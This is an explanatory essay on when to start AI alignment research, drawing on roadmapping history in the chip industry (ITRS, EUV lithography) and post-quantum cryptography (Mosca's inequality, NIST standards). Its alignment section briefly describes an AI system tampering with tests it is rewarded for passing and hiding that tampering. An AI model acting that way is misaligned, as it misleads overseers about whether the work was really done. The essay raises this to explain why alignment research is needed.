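# When to start AI safety research: lessons from industries that plan research years ahead

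## Why some research has to start before it is needed

Some research takes so long that if it starts only when the need appears, the result will come too late. A chip maker must choose a manufacturing method years before the factory opens. A vaccine developer who first studies a virus during the epidemic won't have a vaccine ready for at least the first months. Such industries often work from a *roadmap*, a shared, dated statement of what a field will need, which solutions might meet the need, and when work on each must begin.

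People who work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) face the same kind of decision with less information. Future AI systems may need safeguards that nobody yet knows how to build. Nobody knows when those systems will arrive or how long the safeguards will take to develop.

### Counting back from the need date

The *lead time* of a piece of research is the time from starting it to having a result that people can use. The *need date* is the date by which the result must be in use. When both are known, subtracting the lead time from the need date gives the *latest start date*. If a regulator must have a test method in use by 2032, and the method takes seven years to develop, the work must start by 2025. A team that starts in 2027 will finish in 2034, two years late, unless it finds a way to shorten the work.

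Project schedulers count back from a finish date through whole networks of tasks. *The Forward and Backward Pass*, from the US Government Accountability Office, gives the example of a new house that is ready except for its utilities. The work can finish on January 29 at the earliest. To meet that date, the plumbers must start their two-day test by the 28th, and the heating engineer must start a one-day test by the 29th. Both tests depend on the gas meter. The meter could go in as late as the 28th if only the heating test depended on it, but the plumbers need it by the 27th. Work that several results depend on must be finished in time for the most urgent of them, and basic research is very often work of this kind.

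The heating engineer in this example has a day to spare. Schedulers call this float, which GAO's *Ten Best Practices* defines as how long a task can be delayed before the project's finish date moves. The longest chain of tasks, called the critical path, sets the earliest date the project can finish, so speeding up a task off that path does not bring the date forward.

Some projects also include *calendar-bound steps*, which more people or faster researchers cannot shorten much, such as building a factory or following patients for a year. Suppose that three of the seven years in the earlier example go to calendar-bound steps and four to other work. If researchers do the other work twice as fast, the lead time falls to five years and the latest start date moves from 2025 to 2027. In general, a project with *C* years of calendar-bound steps and *W* years of other work takes *C* + *W*/*s* years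 if researchers do the other work *s* times as fast. The total never falls below *C*, so even infinitely fast researchers would have to start by 2029 in this example.

### Where roadmaps came from

The usual history of roadmapping begins at Motorola, the American electronics company. In the mid-1970s its managers wanted to line up expensive technology programmes with the products they hoped to sell. Charles Willyard and Cheryl McClees described the method in a 1987 article, which *Technology roadmapping* (Kerr and Phaal) identifies as the first journal paper on the subject. *Roadmapping for strategy and innovation* (Phaal, 2020) reports that Motorola's first published roadmap covered car radios and looked ten years ahead. It was part of a file of eight documents, which also included a technology forecast, an allocation of engineers and money, and a "minority report" that brought senior managers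 any promising idea lacking a consensus or a persuasive advocate.

Kerr and Phaal searched older archives and found that others had drawn roadmaps earlier. In 1963 engineers in the American space programme drew a "coarse roadmap of space missions", a grid of nine boxes running from uncrewed flights in Earth orbit to regular crewed flights to the planets. In 1967 Boeing charted how the instruments on a planned 1973 Mars mission might develop over three later missions. In 1976 a Lockheed study of civilian uses for remotely piloted aircraft included a chart with separate layers for customers, aircraft and research. European firms published the layered form that became standard about twenty years later.

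Phaal and Muller (2009), in *An architectural framework for roadmapping*, describe the standard form of a roadmap, a layered chart with time along the horizontal axis. The top layer holds the reasons for acting, which are market needs and other outside pressures. Products sit in the middle. The bottom layer holds what a firm needs to make them, chiefly technology, skills and money, and many roadmaps give research its own layer beneath technology. The length of the time axis depends on the industry. Phaal and Muller have seen software companies look two or three years ahead and energy planners look a hundred, and they think about ten years suits many firms. They consider the coming year the most important part of the chart because people turn that part into budgets.

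*Fundamentals of Technology Roadmapping* (Garcia and Bray, 1997), a guide written at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, uses the example of an energy-efficient car to show how each layer leads to the next. The need is for a car that uses less fuel, and the target is 80 miles per gallon by 2005. To reach it, engineers may have to control the engine more finely, adjusting it every few milliseconds, which requires a processor of a certain speed by a certain date. The planners then list the technologies that might provide that speed, estimate how fast each will mature, and choose which to pursue. If the uncertainty is high, they may pursue several at once and schedule points at which to drop the less promising ones.

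This is like the house example, with research in place of meters. Unlike a plumber, who knows how long a plumbing test takes, a planner who works back from the 80-mile car has to estimate how long it will take to do work that nobody has done before.

People who use roadmaps tend to say that making one is more useful than having one, because the process gets marketing staff and researchers to talk to each other. Willyard and McClees said this about Motorola's roadmaps, and later guides repeat it. They may well be right, but this benefit gives outsiders no reason to trust the dates in a roadmap.

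### Forecast, requirement or plan

"80 miles per gallon by 2005" can mean at least three things. As a *forecast*, it means carmakers will be selling such a car by then. As a *requirement*, it means such a car has to exist by then if the country is to hold its fuel use below some level. As a *plan*, it means named companies commit to building the car with a stated budget.

Writers on management have tried for decades to distinguish planning from forecasting. Armstrong (1983) wrote in *Strategic Planning and Forecasting Fundamentals* that planning concerns what a firm should do, and forecasting concerns what will happen if the firm tries to do it. In *Forecasting, planning and goals*, a section of their textbook, Hyndman and Athanasopoulos complain that businesses still confuse the two, and often set goals with no plan for reaching them and no forecast of whether they are realistic.

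Roadmaps can cause this confusion because one document can serve several of these purposes. Garcia and Bray list forecasting among the uses of a roadmap, define its targets as values that a technology must reach by a certain date, and leave the projects to a separate implementation plan. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001), which the chip industry shared, presents its dates both as best estimates and as a challenge to the industry to keep up its historical pace. NASA made the distinction clearer in a presentation of its technology roadmaps for 2015 to 2035, which labels the roadmaps "What We Could Do" and the budget process "What We Will Do".

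Scoring a roadmap for accuracy requires deciding what kind of statement each date was. Forecasts are the easiest to score. Their *slip* is the gap between the roadmap's date for an event and the date it happened. An event that comes three years early counts as much as one that comes three years late, though the early arrival is the worse error for someone preparing a safeguard. The engineers who presented the 1963 space roadmap said a lunar base probably belonged in the latter half of the 1970s. No such base exists in 2026, so the slip is more than 46 years and still growing. They also placed crewed flights to Mars or Venus "probably" after 1980, and no delay can prove that forecast wrong because it set no latest date.

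Requirements need a different test, because a requirement is a conditional statement. For example, the planners of the 80-mile car might decide that they must have a faster processor by 2002. If the processor arrives in 2005 and the car in 2008, the planners have missed their target but were right about what the car depended on. They would be wrong if the car reached the market on time with the old processor. Judging them only by the delay would count the first case as a failure and the second as a success.

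Anyone scoring a plan also has to check whether it was funded. If a laboratory asks for ten years of funding, receives three and then misses its date, that doesn't show its schedule was wrong. The 1963 roadmap used asterisks to mark the missions that the government had already authorised, and a fair scorer would judge those dates more strictly than the others.

Published forecasts are also harder to evaluate because people react to them. When suppliers and laboratories all work towards the same year, the event may arrive on time partly because it was on the roadmap, in which case the accurate date reflects coordination as much as foresight. A warning can have the opposite effect if it prompts people to prevent what it predicted. The dates may not be chosen neutrally either, since people who hope to attract resources have some motive to make the goal look near. Robert Galvin, who ran Motorola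 when the company took up roadmapping, wrote in 1998 that roadmaps "attract resources from business and government" (quoted by Kerr and Phaal).

### Why alignment research is harder to time

*Alignment research* is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. This is difficult because developers train modern AI systems on examples and feedback rather than writing out their behaviour line by line, so they cannot look up what a system will do in a new situation. A system rewarded whenever a program passes its tests may learn to fix the program, or it may learn to tamper with the tests. Alignment researchers try to find training methods that teach the system to fix the program, and ways to detect tampering when a system is good at hiding it.

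The need date for this research is when AI gains the capability that makes the result necessary. For example, a method for supervising systems that outperform their supervisors has to be in use by the time those systems are. Nobody knows when that will be, and forecasters' estimates of when AI will reach a given level of ability can differ by decades.

The lead time is just as uncertain. The GAO could list task durations in its house example because people have tested plumbing many times before. Alignment researchers are often trying to do something for the first time, and some of the problems may have no solution of the kind they are looking for.

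The latest start date is harder to estimate when both the need date and the lead time are uncertain than when only one is. Suppose, for illustration, that the research will be needed sometime between 2028 and 2036 and will take three to ten years. The latest start date then falls anywhere from 2018 to 2033, so the research could already be eight years late or could wait another seven.

AI progress can also change both the need date and the lead time. Faster progress brings the need date closer, and it may shorten the lead time if AI systems take over part of the research, though calendar-bound steps limit how far. In the earlier example, a result needed by 2032 with a lead time of seven years had to be started by 2025. If AI progress brings the need date forward to 2029 and cuts the lead time to five years, the latest start date moves to 2024, and researchers lose a year despite the help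 from AI. If the need date moves only to 2030 and the lead time falls to three years, the latest start date moves to 2027, and they gain two years. Much of the disagreement over whether alignment research can wait for better AI is about which of these cases is closer to the truth.

Alignment research also differs from the car example in who controls the deadline. An industry that sets its own target can postpone it when the work runs late, but alignment researchers mostly cannot postpone the day a company finishes training a more capable system, unless developers or governments agree to delay it.

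Roadmapping can partly deal with uncertain needs. Garcia and Bray advise planners to write several scenarios and look first for needs that appear in all of them. For needs that are critical in only one scenario, but one too probable to ignore, they suggest treating part of the work as insurance and adjusting the amount as the uncertainty changes. That seems sensible for alignment research as well, but it doesn't settle how much of this work to do or how early to start. A planner who waits for the uncertainty to shrink needs to be sure that enough time will remain to do the research.

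Makers of chips, codes, spacecraft, weapons, reactors and vaccines have all had to start research based on dates that might be wrong. AI companies now publish safety plans with their own dates. Comparing the dates in each case with what happened raises the questions of whether alignment researchers can use roadmaps to decide when to start, and which of their work cannot wait for a better estimate.

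## Semiconductors: a shared roadmap from 1992 to 2016

A computer chip is a piece of silicon that carries transistors, which are tiny electrical switches, and the wires that connect them. Chip makers have long made chips cheaper and more capable mainly by shrinking the transistors and wires. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised his estimate to every two years. People call this trend Moore's law.

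Each reduction in size requires new machines, materials and chemicals, most of which chip makers buy from other companies. These must all be ready at about the same time, because a new light source is no use without masks and coatings that work with it. Suppliers therefore need to know years ahead what chip makers will want. Between 1992 and 2016 they could look it up in a public roadmap that covered the next fifteen years. The roadmap set dates for hundreds of measurable targets, and many of those dates have now passed.

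### How the industry wrote it

American chip makers started planning together because they were losing ground to Japanese firms, which overtook them in market share in the mid-1980s, according to Kyu's *Semiconductor Technology Roadmaps*, a study of the published editions. Spencer and Seidel's *International Technology Roadmaps* describes what followed. SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chip makers, held planning workshops in 1987 and 1988. In 1991 nearly 100 people met in North Carolina to ask whether the country could make chips with features of 120 nanometres (nm) by 2000, roughly one generation ahead of the forecasts. People in the industry generally thought it could, but were less sure the result would be worth the cost. In November 1992 Moore chaired a three-day workshop in Texas where about 200 people from companies, universities and government drew up the first full roadmap.

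The Semiconductor Industry Association sponsored that workshop and published new editions in 1994 and 1997 as the National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (NTRS). By then chip makers and their suppliers had factories all over the world, so in 1998 the association invited its counterparts in Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to join. Together they produced the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), which they rewrote every two years and corrected in the years between.

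A coordinating committee first used Moore's law to set overall targets for each year, such as the size of the smallest features and the number of bits on a memory chip. In 1994 the committee assumed that complexity would keep quadrupling every three years until 2010. Many experts doubted this, but Spencer and Seidel report that nobody could agree on how to model a slowdown, so the committee kept the trend. Working groups for each part of the process then worked out what their own field had to deliver to meet the overall targets.

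These groups had 839 experts in 2001, more than half of them from chip makers. The ITRS for that year explains that the committee deliberately kept the top table ambitious because the working groups tended to become conservative about their own fields. The groups also tied their detailed tables to the top one, so if a main target moved forward by a year, the figures that depended on it moved too. Most of the dates therefore show when something would be needed if the industry stayed on Moore's law. The 2013 ITRS calls itself "not so much a forecasting exercise" as a guide to where research should focus.

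In 2001 the planners counted a technology as in production once one company was shipping more than 10,000 chips a month from full production equipment and a second company had followed within three months. The roadmap's dates therefore referred to the leading companies, and many factories used older methods for years afterwards.

Each generation of manufacturing was called a *technology node*, with features about 0.7 times the size of the previous generation's. That halves the area of each component, so twice as many fit in the same space. The ITRS named its nodes after the half-pitch of memory chips, which is half the distance from one line to the next in the densest pattern.

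### The red brick wall

Planners coloured each target in the tables by whether manufacturers knew how to meet it. White meant they had a solution and were refining it, yellow meant they knew of one, and red meant they knew of none. Targets get harder with time, so red cells filled the later columns, and people called the point where the red began the "red brick wall".

How soon a problem would block progress affected who worked on it. Kyu explains that the planners expected companies to pay for their own work on the next two generations. Companies, universities and governments would share the research on the two after that, where alternatives existed but nobody had shown that they worked. The planners expected mostly universities, government laboratories and consortia to look for new ideas for the fifth generation, twelve to fifteen years away.

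Readers tended to assume that every number in the tables would reach production, whatever its colour, and the 2001 planners warned them against this. They wrote that the industry would eventually reach some red targets, perhaps late, but would never reach others, because somebody would find a way around them or because progress would stop. This makes the red numbers hard to score, since almost any outcome is consistent with what the planners wrote.

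The position of the wall is easier to check. In 1999 the planners thought that the industry might be unable to shrink features below 100 nm, a problem it would reach by 2005. In 2001 they brought the date forward from 2005 to 2003 because progress had been faster than expected. Kyu dates the first 90 nm microprocessors to May 2004, so chip makers got below 100 nm at about the time the planners had thought they might get stuck there.

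Kyu also followed one target through successive editions. In 2001 the planners wanted the area of a single memory cell to fall from 0.135 square micrometres to 0.0041 by 2013, and nobody knew how to make a cell that small. Researchers had a solution by 2007, and the industry had it ready by 2013, which Kyu describes as barely in time. Meanwhile the planners relaxed the 2013 target to 0.0061 in 2003, then tightened it to 0.0038 in 2009 and 0.0031 in 2011. The 2013 edition gives 0.0047 for that year. The original estimate, made twelve years ahead, was closer to this than any of the revisions, and the one made two years ahead was the furthest off. The breakthrough seems to have made the planners too optimistic about further progress. This is only one target, but it is a reason not to assume that updating a roadmap always makes it more accurate.

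Planners could see so far ahead because of a formula the engineer Robert Dennard worked out in 1974. It describes how a transistor's voltage, current, speed and power change when all its dimensions shrink by the same factor. Kyu argues that the whole method depended on this formula. Planners could project requirements with simple arithmetic, and scientists understood the effects of shrinking well enough to predict when an existing solution would fail. A red brick wall for alignment would be very useful, because it would show the level of AI ability at which present training methods stop working. But nobody has a formula as reliable as Dennard's for how AI systems behave as they become more capable.

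### Reading one chart

The roadmap's advice on what to start and when is clearest in its charts for lithography, the step that prints the pattern on the chip. A machine shines light through a mask that carries the pattern, and lenses focus the image onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive film called a resist. The 2005 ITRS puts lithography, including masks, resists and measurements, at 30–40% of the cost of making chips. Shorter wavelengths print finer lines, so over the decades chip makers had moved in steps from blue light to 193 nm ultraviolet.

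*ITRS lithography roadmap* (Neisser and Wurm, 2012) reproduces the chart from the 2009 edition. The chart covers 2009 to 2022, and each row lists the technologies that might print one node, from 45 nm down to 11 nm. Bars show when research, development and trial production should take place, followed by continuous improvement once the factories are running. The label "narrow options" marks the date by which the industry has to reduce its list of candidates.

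For the 22 nm node, the chart lists four candidates and a deadline of the end of 2012 for choosing among them. Memory makers were due to print lines that fine in about 2016, so the planners allowed at least three years between the choice and full production. For 16 nm, the chart lists six candidates and a deadline of the end of 2015. The industry set deadlines because it could not afford to develop machines, masks, resists and measuring equipment for every candidate, so it had to settle on one or two early enough to get them ready.

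The 2011 edition kept the same deadlines, but its list of candidate methods for 22 nm memory chips and processors was no shorter than before, and almost all the 16 nm candidates remained. Only flash memory makers had chosen a method for 22 nm.

Neisser and Wurm say that technical progress had not slowed, but every candidate still had a serious problem. The light sources for extreme ultraviolet lithography were too dim, and its masks needed 50 to 100 times fewer defects before they could be used to make processors. Nanoimprint, which presses the pattern into a liquid film like a stamp, left defects and wore out its stamps. Writing directly with electron beams needed no mask, but it became slower as the features got smaller. Printing each layer in several passes worked, but each pass added to the cost.

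Planners can count back from the date a technology is needed to work out when they must choose an approach, but their experiments may not have shown by then which choice is right.

### Why 193 nm light lasted so long

The choice was hard because the industry had run out of shorter wavelengths that its lenses could focus. The finest half-pitch that a lens can print in one exposure is

0.25 × λ / NA

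where λ is the wavelength and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. In air NA cannot exceed 1, so light of 193 nm cannot print a half-pitch below about 48 nm.

The industry had planned to move next to 157 nm light, which would have lowered this limit to about 39 nm. In February 2003, *Intel Gets Extreme in 2009* (Halfhill, 2003) reported that the move was due in 2005. It needed new resists, and lenses made of calcium fluoride, which was hard to obtain. Then engineers found that they could put water between the lens and the wafer, a method called immersion lithography. Water has a refractive index of 1.44 at 193 nm, which raises the limit on NA to 1.44 and lowers the smallest half-pitch to about 34 nm. In effect, the water shortens the wavelength from 193 to 134 nm, so it reduced the half-pitch more than 157 nm light would have, without the new lens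 materials.

In a comment under Semiconductor Engineering's *Why EUV Is So Difficult*, Mark LaPedus recalls that Intel dropped 157 nm in 2003 and other companies followed. He blames the supply of calcium fluoride but suspects the industry may really have decided to put its money into extreme ultraviolet. By 2005 the roadmap no longer listed 157 nm as a likely solution.

To get below 34 nm, chip makers turned to multiple patterning. In one common version, they print lines at twice the final spacing and coat the sides with a thin film. They then etch away the original lines, leaving two narrow walls where each one stood, which doubles the density. Repeating the process doubles it again. This works well for long parallel lines, but a circuit also needs those lines cut to length and joined through small holes, which takes further exposures. Semiconductor Engineering reports that a design needed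 about 40 mask layers at the 45 nm generation and 60 at 14 nm. A manager at Samsung expected 80 to 85 at 7 nm without a new light source. Each layer takes a day or more to process, so a wafer would spend almost five months in the factory.

### Extreme ultraviolet lithography, ten years late

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of about 13.5 nm. Yen's *EUV lithography* dates the start of EUV research to the mid-1980s. Glass and air both absorb EUV, so lithography machines that use it have to work in a vacuum with mirrors instead of lenses, and even the mask is a mirror. In 1997 Intel, AMD and Motorola helped found a consortium to share the basic research, and IBM had joined by 2003.

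Intel announced in 2003 that it would mass-produce chips with EUV in 2009, on its 32 nm process. IBM refused to name a date. According to Halfhill, IBM refused because nobody knew when the machines would be widely available, when suppliers could make enough flawless mask blanks, or how long the older kind of light would remain useful. IBM's judgement turned out to be better, as EUV didn't enter high-volume production until 2019, ten years after Intel's date and more than 30 years after the research began.

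Intel met its planned date for the 32 nm process but made the chips without EUV, which it had planned to use. Its 2011 slides, *Components Research Enabling Breakthroughs Technology*, date the process to 2009.

The light source caused most of the delay. In the design used by ASML, the only maker of EUV machines, 50,000 droplets of molten tin fall through a vacuum each second. A laser hits each droplet twice, first to flatten it and then to turn it into a plasma that gives off EUV light. About 5% of the laser's power becomes EUV light, and the mirrors absorb so much of it that only about 4% gets through the machine. Chip makers wanted a 250-watt source, but in 2016 ASML was moving from 80 watts to 125.

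Through most of these years EUV seemed to be a few years away. In 2005 the planners thought it was the most likely method for printing a half-pitch of 32 nm. In 2012 Neisser and Wurm expected the machines due in 2013 to be good enough for pilot production at 22 nm. In 2016 chip makers expected it in 2018 or 2019. They were right, although anyone who had followed the earlier forecasts had good reason to doubt them.

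The roadmap was also wrong about when the industry would need EUV. In 2001, planners wrote that optical lithography would fall short at 45 nm, which they expected in 2010, and that something like EUV would have to replace it. By 2012, factories were printing a half-pitch of 32 nm with 193 nm light. The industry had made a similar mistake before. SEMATECH's 1987 lithography workshop considered X-rays for 350 nm features, but chip makers ended up printing those with a light source they already had, a decision they made only in 1994.

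EUV arrived very late, but so did the need for it, and in the meantime the industry had an expensive fallback that worked. AI developers may not have a comparable fallback. If a method for supervising a very capable system isn't ready, their only reliable option may be to hold the system back.

### How the targets turned out

The table compares some target dates with what happened. All the targets come from the roadmap except the EUV date, which was Intel's.

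| Target | Set in | Expected | Outcome | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 nm features | 1994 | 2004 | 2001 | 3 years early |
| Half-pitch of 22 nm | 2001 | 2016 | 18 nm by 2018 | about on time |
| High-k gate material | 2001 | about 2005 | 2007 | 2 years late |
| Double-gate transistors | 2001 | about 2007 | 2012 | 5 years late |
| 450 mm wafers | 2001 | 2013 | still a future project in 2013 | missed |
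| Gate length of 9 nm | 2001 | 2016 | 20 nm in 2018 | missed |
| Clock speed of 28.8 GHz | 2001 | 2016 | a little over 3 GHz | missed |
| EUV in mass production | 2003 | 2009 | 2019 | 10 years late |

The 1994 planners allowed three years for each node, but the industry took two, so it reached 250 nm a year early, 180 nm two years early and 130 nm three years early. Reaching 130 nm that soon came close to meeting the goal of 120 nm by 2000, which people had thought might not be worth the money.

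Later nodes need more care to score because their names no longer describe anything on the chip. IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* (2020), which succeeded the ITRS, lists the "7 nm" processors of 2018 with a half-pitch of 18 nm and a gate length of 20 nm. Semiconductor Engineering calls 7 nm "a marketing term". The 2001 target for 2016 would look four years too cautious if judged by names, since "22 nm" processors went on sale in April 2012, but it was about right by measured half-pitch. Extending the 2001 trend by two years gives about 17 nm for 2018, which is very close to the actual 18 nm for a projection seventeen years ahead.

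The roadmap's forecasts of speed were much less accurate. In 2001 it projected that clock speed, the rate at which a processor works through its steps, would rise from 1.7 GHz that year to 6.7 GHz in 2007 and 28.8 GHz in 2016. Keast (2006) noted that no processor had passed 4 GHz, and a decade later speeds were still just above 3 GHz.

The reason lies in Dennard's rules. When a transistor shrinks and its voltage falls in proportion, it switches faster and each square millimetre of the chip still uses the same amount of power. But the gate, which turns the transistor on and off, sits on an insulating layer that has to get thinner as well. By 2003 this layer was about 1.2 nm thick, or three to four molecules, and making it any thinner would have let too much current leak through. Kuhn (2009), in slides from Intel, puts the end of classical scaling at the 130 nm node, which chip makers had reached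 the same year the planners set the 28.8 GHz target. After that node, running chips faster also made them produce more heat.

In the same 2001 edition, the group responsible for chip design warned about heat. It projected that within fifteen years the power of a fast processor would be 25 times what its package could handle. The speed target depended on somebody solving this problem, and nobody did. Hundreds of experts had not resolved the conflict between the speed target and the power projection, even after three international meetings.

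High-k materials reduced the leakage by letting the gate control the transistor through a thicker insulating layer. Semiconductor Digest's *Look Now for Answers in the Next Decade* reports that their introduction in 2007 cut leakage by more than a factor of 100. Until then, chip makers relied on strained silicon, a crystal stretched or squeezed so that current flows through it more easily. Double-gate transistors, which control the current from more than one side, reached the market in 2012 as the FinFETs in Intel's 22 nm processors. A FinFET has its channel in an upright fin.

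The gate length fell more slowly than anyone had planned. IEEE's tables from 2020 run to 2034 and never go below 12 nm.

Larger wafers were meant to raise productivity. A wafer 1.5 times as wide has 2.25 times the area and so yields at least 2.25 times as many chips. The planners expected the move from 300 mm to 450 mm wafers to come twelve years after the previous change of size, although they admitted it was far from clear that such large crystals could be grown cheaply. In 2013, the year the change was due, the ITRS was still discussing how 450 mm factories might one day use improvements made in existing factories.

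These results suggest that the roadmap's forecasts were accurate for feature size but poor for how the industry would make the features and what else would improve as features shrank. This is awkward for research planners, because the research is about which method to use.

### Did the roadmap come true because firms worked to it?

Suppliers planned their products around the roadmap, and the American government used it to set priorities for research funding. The 2001 planners remarked that companies treated its figures as targets to reach ahead of schedule, which soon made parts of it obsolete. Its forecasts of feature size may therefore have been accurate more because companies coordinated around them than because the planners had foresight.

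One reply is that the same companies missed the same roadmap's targets for clock speed, gate length and wafer size. This shows that setting a target doesn't guarantee that an industry will meet it. The roadmap may still have affected feature size, because coordination may help only where a workable solution exists. Clock speed is better evidence here than wafer size, since companies may decline to pay for larger wafers even when they could make them.

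The chip industry had kept up with Moore's law for more than 25 years before the first roadmap appeared. But it started the roadmap because the pace was getting harder to sustain, and the trend might have slowed sooner if suppliers had been left to guess. There is no chip industry without a roadmap to compare with, and Kyu notes that few people have studied whether the roadmaps had any effect.

The early arrivals don't show whether the roadmap sped firms up. Firms that simply followed the 1994 edition would have reached 130 nm in 2004. Trying to beat that date might well have got them there in 2001, but they might also have got there by then without reading the roadmap.

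Most plausibly, the roadmap helped suppliers be ready at the same time, and its forecasts were accurate mainly because they followed a long-term trend. If so, a field without such a trend shouldn't expect a roadmap to make its forecasts as accurate.

### From first research to the factory

The chip industry also has a rule of thumb for lead times. Paolo Gargini of Intel, who chaired the ITRS, said in a talk reported by Techcet (2011) that new kinds of transistor had historically taken about fifteen years to reach the market. Kyu gives twelve to fifteen years as typical. A blog post from the software company Cadence cites IBM experts who counted ten years from academic success to volume production for both the FinFET and a method of making copper wires. The ten-year and fifteen-year figures agree if academic success takes about five years of research.

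Chip makers introduced strained silicon in 2003, high-k gates in 2007 and FinFETs in 2012. As a rule of thumb, research starts twelve to fifteen years before introduction, which means work began in roughly 1988–1991 on strained silicon, 1992–1995 on high-k gates and 1997–2000 on FinFETs. These dates are estimates, and any start date for a line of research is a little arbitrary.

According to the 2013 edition, the ITRS laid the foundations for all three technologies between 1998 and 2000. That was about a full lead time before the FinFET went into production, but only three to five years before strained silicon did, which was much too late to start from nothing. The planners could set a date for strained silicon because other people had already worked on it for years without a roadmap target to meet.

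The roadmap's fifteen-year horizon was therefore about as long as one lead time. If a need first appeared in the last column and researchers began at once, they would finish just in time, with no slack for a failed approach. The position later worsened for memory cells. Kyu finds that the red brick wall was twelve years away in 2001 but only four years away in 2017.

Some of the time goes to steps that unavoidably take months. An engineer who changes an early manufacturing step may have to wait months for the finished wafers to show the result, and a new factory takes nine to twelve months to ramp up to full output.

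The fifteen-year figure also comes only from technologies that succeeded. EUV took more than twice as long, and lithography with 157 nm light never reached production. A planner who allowed fifteen years for a promising idea chosen at random would often find that it wasn't ready in time.

### Why the ITRS ended, and what its successor does

The last edition of the ITRS was for 2015. Kyu reports that the cost of a new factory had doubled about every four years and reached 14 billion dollars that year. By then, many companies had stopped keeping up and were paying specialist manufacturers such as TSMC in Taiwan to make their chips. A shared public plan is less useful when only a few companies can afford to follow it.

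The industry also no longer had a single goal. For years the planners could derive most requirements from the next generation of memory chips. By 2013 phones and tablets had become the main market. Their makers cared less about speed than about low power and fitting radios and sensors into a small space. The planners also expected ordinary shrinking to reach its physical limits in the 2020s.

IEEE, the engineers' professional association, runs the successor, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS). It covers whole systems as well as the chips inside them, and its projections are more modest. IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* (2016) projected that basic circuits would get 22% faster with each new node up to 2030, but only 9% faster after accounting for the resistance of the finest wires. The 2001 planners had expected clock speed to rise by about 21% every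 year.

The method has changed less. In the 2020 edition, the lithography team starts from a separate roadmap for devices, polls its members on the options and their timing, and colours the tables white, yellow and red as before. Now that EUV works, the team worries less about printing fine lines than about defects, alignment between layers and cost. It expects the half-pitch to stop shrinking at 8 nm in 2028, and processor makers to pack in more transistors by building upwards from 2031.

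## Post-quantum cryptography: replacing codes before a machine can break them

The chip planners could count back from a trend that had held for decades, but cryptographers, who design codes and look for ways to break them, had no such trend. They have known since 1994 that a large enough quantum computer would break the codes that protect most internet traffic, but nobody could say when one would exist. As of December 2026, none is publicly known to exist. Cryptographers had to start replacing the codes without a date because the work takes so long.

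### What the machine would break

When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers must agree on a secret key over a line others can read. They do this with public-key cryptography, in which each party publishes one key and keeps a matching one private. Software makers use similar mathematics to sign their updates, so a phone can check where an update came from.

All of this works only if the private key is very hard to calculate from the public one. In RSA, the oldest widely used system, the public key contains a number *N* that is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can work out the private key. RSA-2048 uses an *N* of 2,048 binary digits, or 617 decimal digits. No published method would let ordinary computers factor a number that large in a reasonable time.

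In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a way for a quantum computer to factor a number by finding how often a pattern repeats. To factor 15, for example, one can divide successive powers of 2 by 15 and keep the remainders, which are 2, 4, 8, 1, 2, 4, 8, 1. The pattern repeats every four steps. Half of four is two, 2² is 4, and the numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. With a 617-digit number, the pattern is far too long to step through. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can hold a combination of many values at once. It can therefore calculate the remainders for an enormous range of powers together, then make them interfere like waves until the length of the pattern stands out. A similar calculation breaks elliptic-curve codes, the more compact alternative to RSA. Cryptographers knew from Shor's method which codes would fail and why, so they could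 check replacements against a machine that nobody had built.

A spy can also record an encrypted conversation today, including the exchange that set up its key, and read it once the machine works. The NSA (2026), the American signals intelligence agency, warned in December that adversaries are already collecting data for this purpose. Signatures are less exposed, because a forger gains nothing until the machine works. The exception is equipment that checks its updates with a key built into the hardware. If the owner can't change that key, the device stays vulnerable for as long as it is in service.

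### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, put the timing problem into one line. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the number of years it takes to migrate to new codes, and *z* the number of years until the machine arrives. Some secrets will come out too early if

*x* + *y* > *z*

Suppose a hospital has to keep records secret for ten years and needs another ten to change its systems. The second figure is realistic for some organisations. The Quantum Insider's *U.S. Federal Agencies Are Stepping Up for the Quantum Security Transition* (2026) reports that replacing public-key infrastructure can take a decade or more. Suppose also, for illustration, that the machine arrives in 2040. If the hospital starts in 2026, *z* is 14 and *x* + *y* is 20, six years too many. The hospital will finish in 2036, and when the machine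 arrives, a spy who recorded its traffic from 2030 to 2036 will be able to read records that should still be secret.

The need date is 2030, ten years before the machine arrives, and the latest start date was 2020. For signatures, *x* is close to zero, so the hospital could wait until 2030 to start replacing them.

The inequality leaves out the time it takes to develop the new codes. In 2020 the hospital would have had no approved standard to migrate to. The standard-setters needed eight years to produce one, so they would have had to start by 2012, four years earlier than they did. If the machine doesn't arrive until 2050, they started six years earlier than necessary.

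### How NIST chose the replacements

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets the codes that the American government uses, and much of the world adopts them. In December 2016 it invited cryptographers everywhere to submit designs that would resist a quantum computer and to attack one another's submissions. It accepted 69 designs into the first round, announced its first four choices in July 2022 and published three standards in August 2024.

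Two of the three standards use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Such a grid is easy to describe, but finding the grid point nearest to a given position is very hard. ML-KEM relies on this difficulty to protect key agreement, and ML-DSA relies on it to protect signatures. The third, SLH-DSA, also makes signatures but relies only on hash functions, which reduce a file to a short fingerprint.

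During the competition, researchers broke the smallest versions of two designs that had reached its later stages. Rainbow, a design from 2005, was one of three signature finalists when Ward Beullens published *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop* in February 2022. The title accurately describes the attack on Rainbow's smallest key size. In July NIST kept SIKE, a key-agreement design based on work from 2011, for a further round. Within weeks, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru's *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH* (2022) showed that its smallest version could be broken in about an hour on a single processor core.

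Neither attack needed a quantum computer, and both designs had been public for more than ten years. If NIST had been in a hurry in 2020, it could easily have standardised Rainbow, which it had just named as a finalist.

These failures explain why NIST kept more than one mathematical family. Cryptographers cannot prove outright that a practical public-key code is secure. They can sometimes show that breaking it would be as hard as solving some well-studied problem, but they believe that problem is hard because capable people have tried to solve it and failed. A single discovery may therefore break every code in a family, but codes based on an unrelated problem will probably survive.

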